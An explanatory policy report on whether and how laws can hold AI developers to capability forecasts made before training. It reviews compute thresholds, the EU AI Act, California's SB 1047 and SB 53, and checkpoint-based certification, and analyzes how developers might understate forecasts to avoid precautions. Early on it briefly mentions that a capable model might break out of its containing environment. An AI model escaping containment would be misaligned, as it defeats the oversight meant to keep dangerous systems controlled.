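# Holding AI developers legally accountable for their pre-training capability forecasts

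## Why would a law depend on a forecast made before training?

A capability forecast is a statement, made before an AI model is trained, of what the finished model will be able to do. Developers make these forecasts for themselves because large training runs are expensive and they want to know what they will get for the money. A law might also need them, because some precautions against a dangerous model take longer to set up than the model takes to train. To require those precautions in time, the law has to rely on an estimate of what the model will be able to do. That estimate usually comes from the developer, who has to pay for the precautions if the forecast is high. Holding developers accountable means attaching legal consequences to their forecasts, so that they have a reason to forecast carefully and report what they actually believe.

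### Building and testing a model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a large collection of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the field, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the large first run, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the weights change slightly with each mistake. This builds general ability and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then adds further training, on narrower material or with rewards for good answers, and tools that let the model browse the web, run programs and work through a plan. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who steals the weights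 can copy it for almost nothing.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly what a thousand such chips would perform in a year at full speed.

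Developers find out what a finished model can do by testing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. A dangerous-capability test is narrower and measures whether the model can do something harmful, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a computer network or designing a biological weapon. Because carrying out the harmful task itself would be dangerous, testers mostly use stand-in tasks and infer from the results whether the model could do the real one.

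### The timing problem

Developers' own safety policies rely heavily on tests of what a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model might cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. A legal duty could also take effect when a model succeeds at such tasks, but it would then bind nobody until there was a model to test.

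Some duties have to begin before a model can be tested, so a law may tie them to a forecast made before training. Many others, such as a rule about who may use a released model, can wait for test results. Security is the clearest example of a duty that can't wait. Bengio and colleagues report that developers could put some protections for model weights in place fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that others, such as securing facilities and hardware supply chains, would likely take years. If a developer starts this work only after an alarming test result, its weights have been open to theft since training began and will stay poorly protected for a long time. Safeguards against misuse pose a milder version of the same problem, because they also take time to build and test. Notifying a regulator is quick, but a regulator that first hears of a model after training can no longer ask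 the developer to train it differently.

A model may also be unsafe even to create. Developers acknowledge this, according to Barnett and Thiergart. A thief could misuse a poorly guarded model, and a capable enough one might break out of the environment that contains it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's policy because it would halt development only after a model had passed the company's "critical" capability threshold. A model with critical capabilities and inadequate protection could then exist for some time before anyone noticed. The paper proposes a credible plan for pausing *before* such capabilities appear, which requires some estimate of when they will.

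Developers who test for early signs of dangerous abilities are still relying on a forecast, but one they haven't written down and so can't be held to. They can test the previous model, or a half-trained version of the new one, for milder "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe this as the standard approach to future models. It assumes that the precursors come first, and that enough training separates them from the dangerous ability for someone to notice and stop. They argue that developers could not rigorously justify either assumption, since a precursor and the dangerous ability might arrive together from a common cause.

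### Compute is a plan, capability is a discovery

Lawmakers who wanted an early trigger for legal duties have so far mostly used training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the rules that use compute thresholds and finds that all of them base their duties on the compute used to train a model, and none on the compute it uses once in service.

A compute forecast is an attractive basis for a law because the developer decides how much compute to use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) points out that developers already estimate compute while planning, from the model's design and the amount of training data, and that outsiders could check the figure afterwards, for instance against the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bill. The final total can differ from the plan, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023)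 acknowledges, but developers plan it carefully for technical and financial reasons. A compute forecast is therefore close to a budget, and a developer that exceeds it knows that it is doing so.

Developers don't set a model's hacking ability before training, as they do its compute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game" (quoted by Barnett and Thiergart). Scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and compute to its error or score, do predict the overall error (the "loss") before training starts. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that abrupt transitions during training break this kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities, which are what a safety law is about. Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous,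 so they suggested defining the regulated models by the data, algorithms and compute used to make them, and not by test performance. How much prediction has improved since then is an empirical question, but developers still have to predict capabilities, whereas they can choose compute.

The main reason not to rely on training compute is that it is a loose guide to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, want them only as a first filter. They argue that a first filter must rest on something regulators can measure easily and early, which rules out capability tests, but that compute alone should generally not determine which protective measures a developer must take. By the estimates they cite, post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly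 from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggested that gains from bigger pre-training runs might be nearing a limit, which would leave compute-based laws aimed at the wrong thing. That now looks too strong, because Bengio and colleagues found a year later that more pre-training compute was still making models better. Caputo's worry still holds in a weaker form, since two models with the same training compute can differ a great deal in what they can do.

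Heim and Koessler also suggest a serious alternative to capability forecasts, in which a law imposes precautions on every model above a compute threshold and lets the developer drop them later if tests show that the model didn't need them. This seems clearly better than relying on forecasts when the precautions are cheap. It works less well for hardening a data center, which can take years, because lifting the duty afterwards doesn't recover the money. It also doesn't cover capable models below the threshold. The case for forecasts is therefore strongest where a duty is expensive and slow to carry out, and where most models above the threshold would turn out not to need it. A compute threshold is enough for a duty to notify, which has none of these features.

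A law can also use a compute threshold to determine which developers must submit forecasts. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the United States approve AI models in roughly the way its aviation regulator certifies aircraft. Developers would need authorization before training any model above a large compute threshold, and their applications would have to include estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, a timetable, and proof of agreed security measures.

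### What a developer might file

An invented case helps here. Say that a regulator has an agreed test of 100 hacking tasks, and that the law requires a hardened data center for any model that will solve 50 or more. A developer is about to train a model. It could file any of these:

- a point score: the model will solve 40 tasks;
- a range: it will solve between 30 and 55, with 90% confidence;
- a probability of crossing the threshold: there is a 20% chance that it solves 50 or more;
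- a comparison: it will do no better than the developer's last model, which solved 35.

A point score is the easiest forecast to check, but unlike a range, it doesn't show how uncertain the developer is. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives a small example of forecasting with ranges, predicting when in training small language models would acquire a particular ability. Across four evaluations, the true moment fell inside the range 39 times out of 40. These forecasts were made partway through training, with a lead time of about 15% of the run, and they concerned when an ability would appear, not how strong it would be. The paper does not claim that the method works on the largest models. A developer could cheat by filing a range so wide, such as "between 0 and 100", that it can never be wrong, so any scheme that accepts ranges has to penalize width.

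A probability forecast directly addresses the legal question of whether the model will cross the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues come close to this by recommending an exemption for models with no reasonable probability of dangerous capabilities, though they put no number on "reasonable". But one result cannot refute a 20% forecast. If the model solves 58 tasks, the developer can say that this had a one-in-five chance of happening, and it may be right. Only a series of forecasts can show that the developer's 20% should have been 60%, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that there will be many generations of models to build a track record on before the dangerous ones arrive.

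A law could avoid absolute capability scores by comparing new models with existing ones. Anderljung and colleagues consider regulating only models expected to outperform the most capable model already shown to be safe. They note that a new model with a better algorithm can beat an older one despite using less compute and data, so judging in advance whether it will do so may be as hard as predicting its score.

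### From the filing to the penalty

Suppose the developer files the point score of 40, skips the hardened data center, and trains a model that solves 58 tasks. Under any scheme, holding the developer accountable takes six steps.

1. Declare. The developer files its forecast before training, and the figure in the file becomes the declared capability.
2. Check. Someone other than the developer looks at how it reached the figure, and perhaps makes a separate estimate.
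3. Measure. After training, testers run the agreed procedure. The result, 58, is the realized capability.
4. Score. The regulator compares the two numbers. Here the overshoot, the amount by which the realized capability exceeds the declared one, is 18 tasks.
5. Excuse. The regulator decides whether to forgive some or all of the miss, because it is small, say, or because its cause was something that no forecaster could have known about.
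6. Penalize. The developer pays for whatever is left.

*Certified Safe* comes closest to the first half of this proposal, with estimates before training, monitoring during it and agreed experiments at the end. By the time anyone measures 58, the weights have spent months in an ordinary data center, and a fine can't undo that exposure. The prospect of a fine therefore has to influence the developer when it fills in the form.

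The consequences a developer should expect depend on why its forecast was wrong. Suppose its researchers wrote in an internal memo that the model would solve about 60 tasks, but management filed a forecast of 40. That would be a lie even if the model went on to solve exactly 40, because the developer didn't believe the number it filed. To prove the lie, a prosecutor would need the memo or a witness, since the amount by which the model exceeded the forecast is at most a reason to investigate.

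Suppose a developer forecasts a new model's score by adding five to the last model's score, without doing any other work. It believes the figure but has no good grounds for it. To punish this, a law needs a standard of competent forecasting to compare the developer with. That standard could include a recommendation by Anderljung and colleagues that developers experiment on small-scale versions of a model before they train the full one. A developer that skipped such experiments would then have to explain why.

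A developer could run the small-scale experiments, let outsiders review its reasoning, file its honest best estimate, and still get 58. Although it did nothing wrong, a law could make it pay on the ground that the public faced the same risk of theft whatever the developer believed. Charging for any wrong forecast is also by far the easiest rule to administer, since the regulator needs only the forecast and the result, not a memo showing what the developer believed. But the charge is more like a price than a punishment, and where capabilities are truly hard to predict, the amount a developer pays depends largely on luck. If the law punished only lies, a developer would be safest having no private estimate at all, so a rule meant to improve forecasts would discourage developers from making them.

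## Does any law already hold developers to such forecasts?

The European Union requires AI developers to forecast how much compute they will use before they train a large model. A developer submits a capability forecast only if it wants to argue that its model will be weaker than the compute suggests. California's legislature considered a stricter approach in 2024. A safety bill would have exempted a developer from most of its requirements if the developer certified, under penalty of perjury, that a model it hadn't trained yet would not be dangerous. An Assembly committee removed that option, and the governor later vetoed the bill. California and New York have since passed laws that regulate what developers publish about risk, but neither law requires a capability forecast.

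### The compute forecast that Europe requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model legally falls in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and in practice this threshold triggers the duties.

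The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these duties, interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it.

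A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and give notice as soon as it learns that the total will cross the threshold. A low compute forecast is therefore of little use for avoiding the law.

The European duties also apply during training, because the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. Throughout that lifecycle, the duties require developers to assess and reduce systemic risk and, where appropriate, to protect the model and the hardware it sits on. European law can therefore require a developer to guard a model's weights before training ends, even if no one has forecast what the model will be able to do.

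### Contesting the label with a capability forecast

Capability forecasts matter when a developer disputes the presumption about its model. Along with its notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because it won't have high-impact capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission asks such a developer for any information it has on the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results", and mentions scaling analyses as one basis for the forecast. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, and the tools it is expected to use, so that officials can assess the claim.

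The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a forecast of modest capability should be harder to defend for a very large model. A developer can't escape the label by promising safeguards for a highly capable model, because the Commission regards such a model as posing systemic risks that its developer has to manage.

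The Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level. It compares the planned model with other companies' models and asks whether it is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Suppose that the best existing models solve 55 of the 100 hacking tasks in the invented test. A developer that forecasts a score of 40 could argue that its model won't be high-impact, but one that forecasts 58 would have a weak case, even if it expects its rivals to reach 80 by the time it finishes training. A relative test is easier to apply because officials don't have to decide how many hacking tasks are too many. But it fits the safety problem badly, because a model that solves 55 tasks is no less useful to a criminal when a competitor's model solves 80.

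A developer that files a forecast keeps all the duties that come with the label while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision, and the developer has a right to reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The Commission can reverse its decision in either case.

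Suppose that a developer forecasts 40, the Commission accepts this, and the finished model solves 58. The developer has to report back and will probably lose its exemption. It is less clear whether the duties also cover the months in between. When the Commission rejects a developer's arguments at the outset, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition. But when it withdraws an earlier acceptance, the guidelines provide only that the model then "becomes" one with systemic risk, and they don't mention backdating. Read literally, the guidelines let the developer keep the relief it gained during training from its low forecast, and there is no penalty for the overshoot itself.

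### Fines, and a forecast in the Code of Practice

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the Commission finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these powers began on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for decisions to accumulate.

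A developer that never notifies the Commission is the clearest target for a fine, and the Commission's guidelines list this case explicitly. Fining a developer for a bad capability forecast is harder. Article 101 covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in answer to the Commission's formal requests, but a developer that contests the label volunteers its forecast. The Commission could probably solve this by formally requesting the forecast and the analysis behind it. The developer could then be fined for a deliberately or negligently misleading answer, but should not be fined for a careful forecast that turned out to be wrong.

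The Commission could also make capability forecasts compulsory without a new AI Act. The current Act empowers it to add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. According to the guidelines, until it does so, only compute thresholds can trigger a developer's duty to notify. If the Commission made a benchmark score a trigger in the same way, developers would have to notify once they knew that a model *would* reach the score, and they could know this before training only by forecasting. The Commission interprets "know" to include what a developer "can reasonably foresee", which is workable for compute, but a developer could claim with some justification that it had not foreseen a test score.

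A different kind of forecast appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Risk tiers are levels of danger that each developer defines for itself, typically by capability. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories have to explain their assumptions.

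This is a capability forecast, and signatories include it in the safety framework they send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. But they forecast a date for their whole line of models, not a score for the model they are about to train, and they face no set penalty if the date proves wrong. The AI Office was also lenient at first about compliance with the Code. The Commission promised in its published answers to common questions that until August 2026 it would treat signatories who had not fully implemented their commitments as acting in good faith. For accountability, the estimate may be most useful as evidence. A company that wrote in its framework that it expected to reach a dangerous tier within a year would struggle to argue, in a filing under the Act, that its next model will be unremarkable.

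### California's limited duty exemption

California came much closer to basing a law on capability forecasts. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, was a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by very large models. The version of 16 April 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as smaller models if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. A developer below the compute threshold would therefore have had to forecast its model's benchmark scores to find out whether the law applied. By June, legislators had dropped the second definition and added a minimum training cost of $100 million to the first.

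The April bill would have imposed expensive duties on developers before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and follow a detailed safety protocol. The developer could not have started training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

A "limited duty exemption" would have freed a developer from these duties. To claim it before training, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and count abilities that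 might appear only after outside experts modified the model. This meant forecasting an upper limit on what anyone could get the model to do, which is harder than forecasting a test score.

Under the bill, a developer could meet this standard before training if the planned model would score lower than some other model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The other model could be one that already had an exemption, or one that was too small for the law to cover and plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A company well behind the leaders could often have made such a claim with some confidence, although a single surprising benchmark result would have made it false. A leading company had no stronger exempt model for comparison, but it could train with the safeguards in place and claim the exemption after testing the finished model.

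A developer that claimed the exemption early had to send the state a certificate explaining its reasons, signed under penalty of perjury. The bill then distinguished kinds of error that correspond closely to the lying, careless and unlucky developers of the previous section.

- A developer that lied in the certificate risked prosecution for perjury.
- A developer that overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks, or weaknesses in its testing, had an "unreasonable" exemption and remained bound by every duty. A risk was foreseeable if a comparable developer, or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already identified it by the time the developer released the model.
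- A developer that made an error in good faith counted as having complied, provided that it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the missing safeguards were in place.

The state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

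The good-faith clause imposed no fine on an honest developer, but the model still had to be switched off, and nobody had to prove what the developer had believed. The developer would have earned nothing from the model during the shutdown. If it expected to need months to build the missing safeguards, it would have had a strong reason to get its forecast right. A developer that had quietly begun building them could have restarted quickly.

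The April bill did not clearly require an exempt developer to check whether its forecast had been wrong. Its requirement to test for hazardous capabilities after training applied only to models without an exemption. The developer that forecast 40 and got 58 was supposed to report this within 30 days, but it could have avoided learning the score by not running the test. Someone else might have discovered the error later, perhaps after an accident. Of the six steps from filing to penalty, the bill provided for a declaration, an excuse and a punishment, but largely left out the measurement that the excuse and the punishment depend on.

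### Why the Assembly committee removed it

The exemption had already changed several times. An earlier version of the bill called it a "positive safety determination" and required every developer of a covered model to consider before training whether it could make one (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). The April amendments made this optional. The text that the California Legislature printed on 5 June no longer required a developer to exclude the possibility of danger, only to give "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

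Two weeks later, in its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed deleting the exemption for two reasons. It found it confusing that developers should assess a model "before it exists", and it quoted an objection by the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that developers could not know whether a model qualified without training and testing it, but could not train it until they had made that determination. It said this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and would stop them from training frontier models.

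The Chamber misdescribed the bill in its argument. The text in front of the committee let a developer claim the exemption before training but did not require it to. A developer that could not predict what its model would do could still train it if it adopted the safeguards, then seek the exemption afterwards based on test results. The comparison route did not depend on testing the new model, either. The objection is fair on a narrower point. If nobody can forecast capabilities well enough, an exemption that depends on a forecast is useless to the companies at the frontier, and developers that claim it anyway are making a sworn statement based on a guess.

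The committee's other reason, unrelated to prediction, was that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might turn out to be harmless. Its answer was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027 onwards. That would help if a whole generation of models proved safe, but it can't separate a dangerous model from a harmless one that used the same compute, which is what the exemption was for.

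Whether the committee was right depends mostly on what the safeguards would have cost. It described the bill's requirements as "not onerous". If that was true, the exemption would have saved developers little and could have left dangerous models outside the law. But protection against well-funded attackers is expensive, and if the bill required it, deleting the exemption would have made some developers pay for security their models didn't need.

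The deletion left some forecasting in the bill. The bill still required developers to write, before training, a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It is hard to write such a protocol without some prediction of what the model will be able to do. But developers would no longer have filed that prediction separately, as a sworn claim that could prove false.

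The threat of perjury remained controversial after the exemption had gone, because developers still had to file other documents under oath. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts opponents' claim that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their products. Wiener replied that "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." He was right about the law, since a California prosecutor has to show that the defendant willfully stated something they knew to be false. A perjury rule therefore does little for the quality of forecasts, because it doesn't cover a developer that believed its number but never did the work to support it.

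Legislators eventually replaced perjury with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. According to Brookings, this may not have mattered much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction. Another late change would have mattered more for forecasts, because the final bill let the attorney general sue a developer only once a catastrophe was imminent or had happened, and no longer for negligent safety practices beforehand. Until then, a developer with poor grounds for believing that its model would be safe could have gone unpunished. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

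### False statements under SB 53

A year later California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The law does not require them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

SB 53 does, however, forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. It excepts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because a statement must meet both conditions, the rule is stricter than a ban on perjury. If a company announced that its models could not help anyone attack a power grid, but had never looked into the question, the exception would not apply even if the company believed what it said. The exception would cover a company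 that had investigated properly and turned out to be wrong. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

It is unclear how far this rule covers forecasts. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a prediction about a model it hasn't trained yet isn't a statement about a frontier model. A court might answer that a company that understates what its next model will be able to do is making a misleading statement about how it manages risk, which the law also forbids. Even if the rule applies, a developer can avoid violating it by publishing no forecast, so a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to advise silence.

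New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It doesn't require developers to file a prediction of a model's capabilities before they train it.

### Checking the forecast during training

The most developed proposal for a duty to forecast comes from Cole Salvador, not from a legislature. His *Certified Safe*, a plan for aviation-style approval of AI models, proposes "checkpoint capability estimates". Before training, the developer would file the capabilities it expects the model to have at several points during the run, each with a tolerance range. At each checkpoint, testers would compare the partly trained model with the estimate. If the result fell outside the range, the developer might have to revise its estimates, add safeguards or pause the run.

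In the invented hacking example, a developer might file a forecast of 5 to 15 tasks for the first quarter of the run, 15 to 25 for the halfway point, 25 to 35 for the third quarter, and 35 to 45 for the end. If the model already solved 31 tasks at the halfway point, the April version of SB 1047 would not have required anyone to notice, but Salvador's scheme would record a miss well before the model reached the 50 tasks at which the law would require a hardened data center.

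Checkpoints can also reduce a developer's incentive to forecast low. Under the European and Californian arrangements, a developer that forecasts low has lighter duties throughout training and faces consequences, if any, only at the end. With checkpoints, a forecast that is much too low fails early, and a pause costs the developer money without a trial, because expensive chips sit idle while it explains the miss. This works only if the regulator actually orders pauses. If a developer can respond to every miss by filing a higher estimate and continuing to train, it can start low and raise the estimate each time.

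As with any forecast by range, a developer will want the tolerance ranges to be as wide as the regulator allows. A less obvious problem is that tests at the halfway point can miss an overshoot, because the model has not yet been through post-training. Testers could find that it solves 22 tasks, well within the range, when the finished model will solve 58. And a developer that does learn of an overshoot halfway through can't build a hardened data center in the time left, so it can keep a dangerous model out of an ordinary data center only by stopping training.

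## What does a developer gain by predicting low?

A developer that predicts low can avoid or postpone paying for precautions. Suppose a law requires precautions costing $50 million whenever a developer declares at least a 20% chance that its planned model will cross a capability threshold, such as solving 50 of the 100 hacking tasks. A developer that privately believes the chance is 40% must pay the $50 million before training if it says so, but if it declares less than 20%, it pays only if testers find that the finished model has crossed the threshold.

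Assume for now that there is no fine. A developer that declares a low figure has a 40% chance of paying $50 million, so it expects to pay $20 million and saves $30 million compared with telling the truth. If testers discover only half of all crossings, its chance of paying falls to 20%. It then expects to pay $10 million and saves $40 million. In general,

expected saving = C × (1 − p × d),

where C is the cost of the precautions, p is the developer's private estimate of the chance of crossing, and d is the chance that testers discover a crossing.

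The saving disappears only if the model is certain to cross and testers are certain to detect it. Even a developer that is sure its model will cross saves $25 million if testers miss half the crossings. The declared figure doesn't appear in the formula, because any figure below 20% lets the developer skip the same precautions. A developer that wants to avoid them therefore has no reason to declare 1% when 19% is easier to defend.

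The low forecast will also usually look correct afterwards. The model has a 60% chance of staying below the threshold, and if testers miss half the crossings, the chance that nobody contradicts the filing rises to 80%. A manager who files low several times may sincerely conclude that the researchers worry too much.

These calculations leave out some costs. For instance, precautions may be more expensive to add later. If they cost $80 million then, the developer expects to pay $32 million and saves only $18 million. But the calculations also leave out everything a developer gains besides the $50 million.

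### Speed, secrecy and fewer questions

The largest of these gains is probably time. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's revenue at $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. Even on the lower figure, new models brought in about $100 million a day. A delay wouldn't cost the company all of this, since customers would keep paying for older models and revenue isn't profit. Still, if precautions hold up a release by several weeks, the delay could easily cost a leading developer more than the precautions do.

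A low forecast also helps a developer keep its research secret and limit its legal exposure. A developer that predicts a big jump in capability has to explain where the jump will come from, which may mean describing its best unpublished research to officials. If the model later causes harm, a plaintiff could also use the forecast in court to show that the developer foresaw the danger.

An unremarkable forecast also attracts less scrutiny. Under Salvador's approval scheme in *Certified Safe*, regulators would get more involved when a model had novel features, and could extend the scheme to a model below the compute threshold because of its projected capabilities. Salvador recognizes that a company might lie about its planned compute to escape the process. He thinks regulators could manage this, because training on that scale requires spending that is hard to hide. But a developer could understate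 the capabilities it expects without hiding any spending.

### How to shade a forecast

A developer can lower its forecast from 40% to below 20% without writing anything its researchers think is false. The simplest way is to choose convenient assumptions. If three reasonable scaling curves point to 38, 47 and 56 hacking tasks, the developer can file the lowest and give a respectable reason for preferring it.

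Builders of large projects similarly predict low costs. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) describes how Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, raised money from investors in 1987 with a prospectus that called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. The World Bank calls this way of estimating the "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan". An AI developer that wants a low capability forecast would instead assume that its research goes badly.

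Leaving planned post-training out of the forecast may be more effective. Suppose the developer is working on a new post-training method that has an even chance of succeeding. It thinks the model has a 65% chance of crossing the threshold if the method works and a 15% chance if it doesn't, so its honest forecast is 40%. If the developer files a forecast for the model "as currently designed", it can declare 15% and add the method later. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors describe the same practice in construction, where people in the trade call it "salami tactics". Promoters introduce components and risks one slice at a time to keep the apparent cost low.

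A developer that can choose its own benchmark can also pick a narrow one. A test of short, self-contained hacking puzzles might show little improvement in a model that has become much better at working through a long attack. A regulator can prevent this by specifying the test in advance, but it can't as easily make the developer investigate. Developers have their own reasons to forecast general ability, since they are about to spend a lot of money on it. They have much less commercial reason to study how good the model will be at attacking a power grid, and if nobody studies this, there will be no internal memo that contradicts the filing.

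### Pressure in the other direction

Salvador argues that developers in his scheme would have strong incentives to predict accurately. Those who predict too high would pay for safety and security measures they didn't need, while those who predict too low would risk a pause in training or closer scrutiny.

The cost of unneeded safeguards tempts a developer to predict low, so the first half of this argument doesn't help against low forecasts. The threat of a pause helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose the precautions take six months to put in place. An honest developer waits six months before training. A developer that files a low forecast has a 40% chance of a six-month pause later, so it expects to lose 2.4 months, or 1.2 if testers miss half the threshold crossings. For honesty to be the better choice, a pause would have to be much longer than the wait it replaces, or much more disruptive.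 It might be more disruptive, since an interrupted run can leave reserved chips idle and a company that has been caught once can expect harder questions about its next model.

Investors and customers push forecasts up more directly, because a developer has to promise a strong model to raise billions of dollars. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus ties the company's success to its ability to keep developing the most advanced and capable models. But this pressure only affects the forecasts that investors see. If the regulator keeps filings confidential, a developer can predict lower capabilities in its filing than it does in public.

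### Could a prospectus expose a low filing?

A regulator could look for low predictions by comparing the forecasts a developer files with what it tells investors. Some of those statements to investors are now public. A company that wants to sell shares on an American stock exchange has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business and risks. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February, has been public since May. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*.

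In its prospectus, Anthropic cites an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 and suggests that this is probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Both the estimate and the plan suggest that the company expects rapid progress, but neither is a forecast of what a particular model will be able to do, so a regulator couldn't use them to contradict a declared 15%.

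The prospectus also contains many warnings, including one quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Anthropic also says it can't guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that had written this would have trouble defending a 1% forecast to a regulator, but much less trouble defending 19%. It could also quote its own warnings as evidence that nobody could have made a better forecast.

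Companies have legal reasons to write cautiously. CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, a Reuters report, notes that the risk section of a prospectus also shields a company from later liability. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called building AI data centers in space "a no-brainer", while the company warned in its filing that they might never be commercially viable. The example concerns data centers, not model capabilities, but it suggests that a prospectus will often be more cautious than executives are elsewhere.

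A regulator would probably learn more from the detailed plans behind the prospectus. If a developer bases its revenue projections on its next model doing weeks of programming without help, officials could reasonably ask why it assumed much weaker programming ability in its hacking forecast.

### What happened with railways and roads

The best evidence on how people forecast when money depends on the forecast comes from transport. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has studied large projects for decades, uses "strategic misrepresentation" to mean deliberately and systematically distorting information for strategic purposes. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he expects it to be the main source of bias in very large projects, where political pressure is greatest, though he thinks honest overoptimism probably contributes too.

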